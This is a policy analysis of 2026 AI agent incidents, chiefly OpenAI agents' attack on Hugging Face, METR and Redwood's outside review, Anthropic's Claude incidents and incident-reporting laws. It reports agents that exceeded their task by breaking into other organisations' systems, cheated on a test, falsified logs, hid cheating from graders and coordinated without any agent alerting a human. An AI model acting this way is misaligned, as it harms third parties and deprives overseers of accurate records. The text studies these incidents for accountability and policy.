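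The order to preserve records came early enough to matter. Nobody outside Tillman's regiment gave a similar instruction before the Rangers burned his uniform. OpenAI says it had already preserved the affected service's storage on 5 July. State officials have stronger powers than a senator writing a letter. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena on 1 October. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was also reportedly stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

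Duball also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood during their review. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. A company can reasonably enforce such rules, but these employees were also best placed to tell the reviewers if the review was missing something.

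## What outside investigators could see at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR and Redwood Research published their review of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August 2026. It was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report (Fortune, 2026). The public learned far more from the review about the AI agents' actions, but very little about those of OpenAI's staff.

### The terms at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI in July and August. METR took no payment, but the researchers used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

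The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The question was fair, since the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. It was also the only one whose answer could shift some of the blame to people outside OpenAI.

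OpenAI also set the formal period, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. On 27 June, within that period, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The researchers could not assess this advice because OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were all out of scope. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

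METR proposed a more ambitious kind of investigation on 28 July, the day before it reached this agreement. According to The Decoder, it wanted AI companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The table compares this proposal with the review METR was able to carry out.

| What METR thought an investigation should cover | What OpenAI's terms allowed |
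|---|---|
| The agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation | Yes, with the unedited reasoning from about 1,300 transcripts |
| Experiments on the models involved | Only on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5 percent of the agents |
| How training had produced the behaviour | Out of scope |
| Whether the incident was part of a broader pattern | Out of scope |
| Whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances | Out of scope |

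The other 95 percent of the agents ran on the research prototype. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a sensible precaution with a model that has just attacked another company, but it also meant nobody could rerun the incident under controlled conditions to find out what had caused it.

The restriction on looking for a broader pattern soon proved important. In a footnote, METR reported that several OpenAI researchers had described a general tendency among the models to set up unauthorised message boards, going back to at least May, but the terms gave the reviewers no way to follow this up. Nine days later, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki.

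### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI originally planned to have the researchers on site for two days. It gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their first draft the researchers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they didn't know how much was missing.

On 3 August the investigators asked for much broader data. They also offered to publish with the data they already had, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying it would need much more time to assemble complete records.

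On their second visit, the researchers tested how complete the records were. They picked messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the activity.

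OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. It invited the researchers back a third time. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the researchers could link 99 to an agent in their collection. They estimated that they now had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

Most of the published analysis comes from this last set of transcripts. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the researchers would have had to publish a much more tentative report based on about a third of the evidence. In the Tillman case, Lieutenant Colonel Kauzlarich reused the previous investigator's witness statements, including some of their gaps. METR and Redwood avoided this by measuring what was missing. OpenAI also deserves credit for confirming their criticism with a larger sample and then supplying most of the missing transcripts.

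### What the agents did

The roughly 1,200 agents on the message board were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack, including over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

OpenAI had said that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, and the transcripts support this. METR added that most of them seemed to be trying to learn how the scoring worked more than to steal answers, so that they could make a cheat look legitimate. They were guarding against a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

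Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one refused to take part. The researchers searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did. On the night Pat Tillman died, by contrast, the private beside him told the company's first sergeant what had happened. Hundreds of agents can evidently take part in an incident without any of them reporting it, so developers need another way to detect such incidents.

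In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) found METR and Redwood's outside report far more alarming than OpenAI's own. He complained that OpenAI's report showed a "distinct lack of self-reflection", especially about the company's decisions and safety culture. METR and Redwood could not make up for that, because those subjects were outside the scope of their investigation.

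### AI models as readers, and logs as evidence

There were over a thousand transcripts, and many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short chunks of text that models process). Three people could not read them all in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and spot-checked the results.

The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers took some time to catch these errors and expected that others remained. They were less confident that they understood this incident than they would be with a simpler one that people could investigate by hand.

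GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest because it had taken part in the attack. The researchers found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected any. A model from another developer might also have been too lenient, but it would not have been reading about its own copies.

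About 7 percent of the transcripts examined contained entries that the agents had falsified, so investigators can't assume that a log is accurate. The researchers found only small and obvious falsifications, but they could not exclude better-hidden ones. Investigators need to treat a log that an agent can alter like a witness statement and check it against records that the agent could not reach. Hugging Face had some of these records, and it reported cutting the agents off on 13 July, which matched the transcripts.

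### How independent the review was

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the researchers had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed some technical details and some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The researchers said they had noted any other redaction that was important to their conclusions.

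OpenAI commented on several drafts as well. The researchers corrected errors in response, but also changed the structure, emphasis and tone.

In another footnote, METR explained that its work depends on good relations with AI companies. It said its researchers were aware that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

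Brigadier General Jones faced a stronger version of the same problem when he had to investigate his superior's conduct in the Tillman case. METR's admission helps readers judge the report, but they can't tell from it which passages would have been different, and they have to trust the researchers' claim that only the presentation suffered.

Critics argued that the review was not independent in any ordinary sense. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the computing credit and kept the right to redact, and could decline to invite the same researchers again. Some thought the researchers should have withdrawn when they could not examine how the agents had begun cooperating. Others feared that OpenAI would get the good publicity of an independent investigation without much of the scrutiny.

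OpenAI used the review this way at least once. When Greg Casar requested logs, the company pointed him to the METR and Redwood report and other documents instead (Casar). He had asked about several incidents, but the outside review covered only one.

The researchers defended the investigation as an "excellent precedent", in Redwood Research's words. OpenAI brought them in nine days after linking its agents to the attack, while its own investigation was still under way. Evidence and memories are better at that stage than three years after the event, which is when Congress questioned officials about Tillman's death. If METR had refused these terms, the public might still not know how many agents were involved.

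These were good reasons for METR to accept the terms, but they are weaker reasons for anyone to accept them again. Another developer could now offer six days and a short list of questions and call that standard practice.

Protecting trade secrets is one justification for such limits. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, said that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property. She thought "it can be done for A.I. providers" too, according to the AI Now Institute. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI cited METR's findings when they called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies (Common Dreams).

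The law firm Quinn Emanuel was less independent of Cruise than METR was of OpenAI, because its clients were Cruise and Cruise's owner. But it read employees' messages and established who had known about the dragging and when. METR and Redwood interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, mostly to understand the agents and the data. The two organizations could not investigate who at OpenAI had known about the message boards before the attack or why the tests continued, which are more important questions for under-reporting.

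### A fourth incident at Anthropic

Outside review also helped uncover an incident at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, before METR had looked at the evidence. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet.

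Anthropic had used an AI agent for this search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material to share with METR. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic made public on 9 September. The company said it had notified everyone affected.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic relied on Claude to judge Claude, much as METR had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol.

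Anthropic's July disclosure is stronger evidence of candour than OpenAI's first statement. Anthropic disclosed serious failures that it says it found in its own records, whereas Hugging Face was already investigating the attack that OpenAI acknowledged. The timing weakens this evidence a little, because many people were looking for similar incidents after 21 July, and Anthropic would have looked much worse if someone else had found these first.

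The fourth disclosure is harder to interpret. Anthropic was due to send the transcripts to METR, so it could no longer count on outsiders not knowing about them, which makes silence riskier in Dye's model. It could perhaps have left them out of the material for METR, but it did not. Either way, the company went through its files again because it expected an outside reader, and it found an incident it had missed for about seven months.

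A separate incident involving Claude Mythos 5 happened during tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute published its own report.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic also publishes assessments of the dangers its models pose. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which an AI model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. It also includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

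In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that section. The reviewers called the review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no transcripts of their own to check it against. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

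Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their conclusion therefore holds only for a limited time, because capabilities change faster than the other parts of the argument.

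Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of the published report would conclude.

Anthropic may have had a good reason for leaving the examples out, since a detailed account of what monitors miss could help people or models evade them. Still, the omission made the company look better, and nobody outside would have known that without the review. Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing that criticism and chose not to, which counts in its favour, but a reviewer's freedom to criticise should not depend on the company's restraint.

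### More access and more redaction

That month, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also gave them company computers and a place to work, and gave up its veto over publication of their risk analysis.

Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

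METR published two reports under these terms on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

The other, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard even to describe.

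| Review | What the reviewers saw | What the company could do to the text | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, August | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and nine researchers | Redact non-public information | Limited quotations and removed some technical details |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | Redact any part, or veto publication | Redacted nothing |
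| Anthropic's research speed, November | The internal risk report and extensive other non-public data | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic therefore redacted nothing from the review for which it had shown METR the least, but a great deal from the one for which it had shown much more. The reviews covered different subjects, and competitors would obviously like to know how a leading developer speeds up its research, so the redactions are not evidence that Anthropic was hiding an embarrassing failure. But they prevent readers from checking METR's reasoning, and METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

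METR's position in November resembled that of the British officers in the Matty Hull case, who had the cockpit recording but could not publish it. When the evidence can't be published, the public has to trust the investigator. That is better than having to trust the party under investigation, provided the investigator can risk annoying that party. The risk is greater for the six people with desks at Anthropic than for the three researchers on a short visit to OpenAI, because the six have more access to lose.

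### Counting incidents across companies

METR had already run a pilot assessment of the danger that AI agents inside frontier developers might start operating outside the companies' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and said that none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

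According to The Decoder, METR had documented 44 incidents by the time it called for root-cause investigations in July. In these incidents, agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, broken out of test environments or faked results. That is enough to show that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated event.

These incidents do not show how often such things happen. To calculate a rate, METR would need to know how many tasks the agents attempted and how many of those someone checked. A collection of known incidents also depends on what people noticed and were willing to share, so a developer that monitors its agents closely may look worse than a careless one. Car makers' crash reports have the same problem. Shrader could not calculate a rate from the friendly-fire incidents he collected for much the same reason.

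Anthropic's figures show how easily a rate can mislead. Its first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, and its last found four in 481 million, or one in about 120 million. The second rate looks better only because Anthropic had added many more transcripts, most of which showed no sign of internet access. The American army's lessons-learned centre similarly made its friendly-fire rate for the Gulf War look better when it included Iraqi casualties in the total.

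A better estimate would need something like the wartime casualty surveys. Outside researchers could choose a week at random and examine every transcript from a particular kind of test, or a random sample if there were too many. They would have to make the selection themselves. METR and Redwood eventually got nearly complete records of one message board at OpenAI for one week, but they were examining that week because something had already gone wrong.

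## What the reporting laws would have caught

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their 2026 incidents voluntarily. California already required frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state, but officials said the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack. New York and Illinois define an incident the same way. The European Union's rules are broader, though they fit awkwardly with a model that OpenAI never released.

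### What counts as a critical safety incident in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" developers and have extra duties. All frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident" involving their frontier models (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

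Much of the definition depends on another term, "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight
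- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. An earlier draft set the threshold higher, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

| What a developer must report | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
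| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, because the damage was far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, which almost exactly matched two items on the catastrophic-risk list, but they did too little damage to qualify.

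A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so Hugging Face could have submitted one.

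The public will see very little of these reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES may pass them to the Legislature, the governor and other agencies, but lawmakers may receive redacted copies, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, Cal OES must also give the Legislature and governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information. If only one or two companies report anything in a year, it will be hard to make the annual report useful without revealing who they are.

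Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for each failure to report, but the law sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers. A large developer also faces a penalty if it breaks its own published safety framework, which must cover risks from using its models internally. OpenAI could therefore have violated the law in the weeks before the attack even if it had no incident to report, depending on what it promised in its framework.

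### Why the state said the attack fell below the threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, whether the portal had received any reports. Snow answered that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but that OpenAI's "did not meet the threshold". In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), no one explains which part of the definition the attack failed to meet. Bauer-Kahan then mentioned 50 people and $1 billion, and Snow did not bring up deception.

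In September a Cal OES spokesperson correctly told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company, but that doesn't explain why the law didn't cover this one.

The clauses that require injury or enormous damage clearly don't apply. It is less clear whether the deception clause does. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, but that public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

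They also thought SB 53's exception for tests probably didn't apply. The exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception against the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exception when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

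Arnold and Llerena thought the last requirement, a demonstrated increase in catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet. Nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential damage somewhat, and this attack hurt nobody and cost far less than $1 billion.

Better evidence of deception came out on 26 August, 16 days after Snow's testimony, in reports that described falsified logs and attempts to hide cheating from automated graders. The number of agents that joined the attack also strengthens the argument about catastrophic risk. The state may still have been right, because a lawyer could reasonably argue that small falsifications during a hacking test are far from mass casualties. But Cal OES gave its answer before the most relevant evidence was public.

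A report to the state would not have added much anyway. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August to send Cal OES a few lines that the public could not read. Its public statement of 21 July was already more detailed. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

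The law would have done no better with the other incidents of 2026. Anthropic's four cases of unauthorised access injured nobody, and the deception clause fits them poorly because Claude's instructions described a simulation. The agents on the German wiki swapped tips on hiding their activity, but it would be hard to argue that edits to a programmers' website demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the wiki incident.

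### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, according to Arnold and Llerena. All the arguments about the Hugging Face attack therefore apply to those two laws too.

New York's RAISE Act is stricter in other ways. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee them, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The start date was 1 January 2027, so the act could not have required a report in July 2026. Even after that date, the shorter deadline applies only to events that developers have to report.

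Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting what agencies can do with developers' assessments of their internal models. They argue that such information is much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois", because the federal government has more expertise in national security. Cal OES can share reports with federal agencies more freely, but it has to receive them first.

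### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those companies use to hire people or run critical infrastructure. Their providers must report any incident that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. An agent taking a hacking test inside OpenAI was not a high-risk system, so Article 73 did not apply, and the European Commission's 2025 proposal to delay the high-risk rules makes no difference to this case.

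Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, is more relevant. Since August 2025, it has required their providers to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission could not impose fines under it until 2 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the details. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta, which also disclosed unauthorised access by its models in 2026, refused. The code expressly covers serious cybersecurity breaches. A company must make a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if it only suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model caused the breach. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, followed by a final report.

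Under the code, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report the Hugging Face attack. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and about 95 percent of the agents ran on a research prototype. The duty to report might therefore depend on the rest, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though all the agents took part in the same attack. The Commission received a report about the German wiki incident, which nobody had to report in California.

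| | California, SB 53 | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 with the code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models, including a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
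| Recipient | Cal OES, or the police or another authority in an emergency | The national market surveillance authority | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publication | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 | No routine publication | No routine publication |
| Power to demand evidence | None for Cal OES | Documents, data and, under conditions, source code | Documents and access to the model for testing |

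The last row matters most if a developer's report is brief or wrong. Cal OES has to review the reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to ask for transcripts. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI's records. Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the causes. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement. It makes developers keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, but it doesn't make them keep the logs of an incident.

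### Who decides whether to report

All of these laws let the developer make the first decision about whether to report an incident, because nobody else can see most incidents. A military unit likewise must decide whether to suspect friendly fire when one of its soldiers dies. The rules differ in how much the people involved need to know before they have to report it.

The U.S. Army requires a unit to act on suspicion. Pat Tillman's regiment did not need to prove who had shot him before correcting his casualty report. SB 53 requires a report only if the event meets the full definition, and a developer may need a long investigation to find out whether a model was deceptive or demonstrated a higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this information. The European code is closer to the Army's rule because it requires only reasonable suspicion.

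A rule triggered by suspicion doesn't guarantee honesty, as Tillman's family discovered, but it did allow the inspector general to establish later that the regiment had broken it. If a developer decides in good faith that its agents' behaviour did not demonstrate "materially increased" risk, an investigator will struggle to show that the decision was wrong, let alone illegal.

The 15-day clock has a similar weakness. It starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident, not when staff first see signs of one. OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' message board on 27 June but did not think it serious enough to stop the test. Even if SB 53 had covered the later attack, that misjudgment would not have started the clock. Car makers have less room to argue about when their clock started, because even a newspaper story about a crash starts it.

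At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan doubted whether any company was complying with SB 53. Snow said Cal OES had since briefed developers on their duties and was writing procedures for handling reports. Cal OES took both steps after the law took effect in January, which made them less useful.

### Protection for employees

If a developer decides not to report an incident, its employees can sometimes raise it themselves. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who take concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

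Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Directors and officers who are not themselves accused see the complaints every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that retaliation probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These are strong protections for the people who qualify. Colonel Nixon could order the Rangers not to discuss Tillman's death outside the unit, but a frontier developer cannot lawfully use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting such a concern to the attorney general.

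The main problem is that few people qualify. A covered employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The on-call staff who handled the June alert would have a good claim to be covered, but a researcher who happened to notice agents leaving each other notes in May might not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Employees who aren't covered can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law.

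The high threshold for incidents weakens that protection too. If a company has no duty to report an event, staying silent does not break the reporting rule, so an employee who goes to the attorney general must rely on catastrophic danger or some other breach for protection. That would have been risky for anyone at OpenAI who knew about the wiki in June.

Outside evaluators and journalists are not on SB 53's list of protected recipients either. The three safety employees OpenAI reportedly dismissed could not have relied on this part of the law for a disclosure to METR, whatever the merits of their dispute with the company. Yet METR was in a much better position than the attorney general to understand such a disclosure.

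### Attempts to change SB 53

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right, but mandatory audits would at least have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to look at its testing before July.

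On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a legal duty to disclose hacks by AI agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it. It wanted developers to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development and to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past another party's security and compromise that party's confidential information.

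That definition would have been an improvement. It doesn't depend on anyone's death or a model's state of mind, and it would have covered the Hugging Face attack and probably Anthropic's four incidents. But it would have missed most of what happened on the German wiki, because anyone could edit the wiki and it held no secrets. The public did not yet know about that episode when OpenAI made its request, although some of the company's officials may have. This doesn't prove that OpenAI drafted the definition to exclude the wiki, but it shows why lawmakers should be careful about letting a company define what must be reported when only the company knows which incidents the definition would leave out.

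Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, welcomed the proposal because many policymakers still did not realise that a model could be dangerous before its release. He also found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny".

The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and the change did not become law. Newsom instead issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on 18 September, which ordered agencies to draft new safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. He had also just signed two laws setting standards for organisations that verify and audit AI systems.

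At a hearing on SB 53 in late October, lawmakers promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). On 18 November the state published the recommendations that Newsom had ordered. According to the state's summary, they include wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The summary does not give a new definition of an incident, which would determine whether the next Hugging Face attack is reportable.

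Newsom leaves office in January 2027. At the start of December, he was planning another order to help agencies implement new AI rules faster (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). The definition of a critical safety incident was still the one he had signed in 2025.

### How low the threshold should be

There are sensible reasons for keeping the threshold high. AI models constantly misbehave in small ways. METR has found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and a law that required a report each time would flood Cal OES with trivial reports. Writing reports during an attack also takes staff away from stopping it. Detailed reports can reveal trade secrets or show other people how to repeat the attack, which is why the Legislature exempted them from public records requests.

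A badly designed reporting duty could discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own transcripts. If every discovery brings a deadline and a possible $1 million penalty, a company might prefer to search less. Arnold and Llerena raise a similar concern that when a law attaches duties to risk assessments without setting minimum standards for them, a company can avoid the duties by doing a worse assessment.

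However, the figures from 2026 suggest that a moderately lower threshold would not produce too many reports to handle. Anthropic's largest search found only four serious cases, and even OpenAI's 100 notices to third parties included some about fairly minor misuse of websites. An agency can read a hundred reports a year. Concern about volume is a good reason not to require a report for every attempt to cheat on a test, but it doesn't justify exempting cases where an agent breaks into someone else's computer.

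The burden of reporting is a weak objection to the current law, since the required report is only a few lines long. The objection would be stronger if the state asked for transcripts and a full analysis of causes. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a simple notice at first and a thorough report once the company has dealt with the incident, or if officials ask for one. Companies could report less urgent events periodically, with some of the information anonymised and combined.

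The best argument for a lower threshold is that SB 53 mostly covers events that would become public anyway, such as an AI model helping to kill 50 people. It excludes nearly all of the incidents most likely to stay hidden, which are those that hurt nobody or that only the developer can see. The American definition of friendly fire similarly excludes shots that hit nothing.

This is particularly awkward for a law meant mainly to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says policymakers may choose bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to help by making companies disclose what they know while the government checks it. The report calls the law a "critical first step" but says California should ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of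 the people behind the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome: one author to Anthropic, another to Cal OES, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI.

A wider duty to report would also be fairer to companies that are already open. At present, a developer that publishes its mistakes, as OpenAI did in August, attracts criticism that a silent one avoids. If every developer had to report the same events, the open ones would be less exposed to this. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on whether information is unexpected, reveals advanced dangerous abilities or exposes a safety failure. Those are good reasons to want a report, but the developer would again have to judge how surprising its own failure was. A trigger that an outsider could check would work better, such as an agent using a computer system or website without its owner's permission. This would cover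 the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, and the system's owner might have its own records.

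## Confidential reporting, outside investigators and third-party custody of evidence

A reporting law works only if somebody inside the company notices an incident and passes it on. Aviation and medicine have spent decades trying to get staff to do this, and a study of American hospitals measured how often they don't. Researchers have suggested reporting systems for AI like those in aviation and medicine. Other proposals would create a federal investigator or change who keeps the logs.

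### How NASA handles a pilot's mistake

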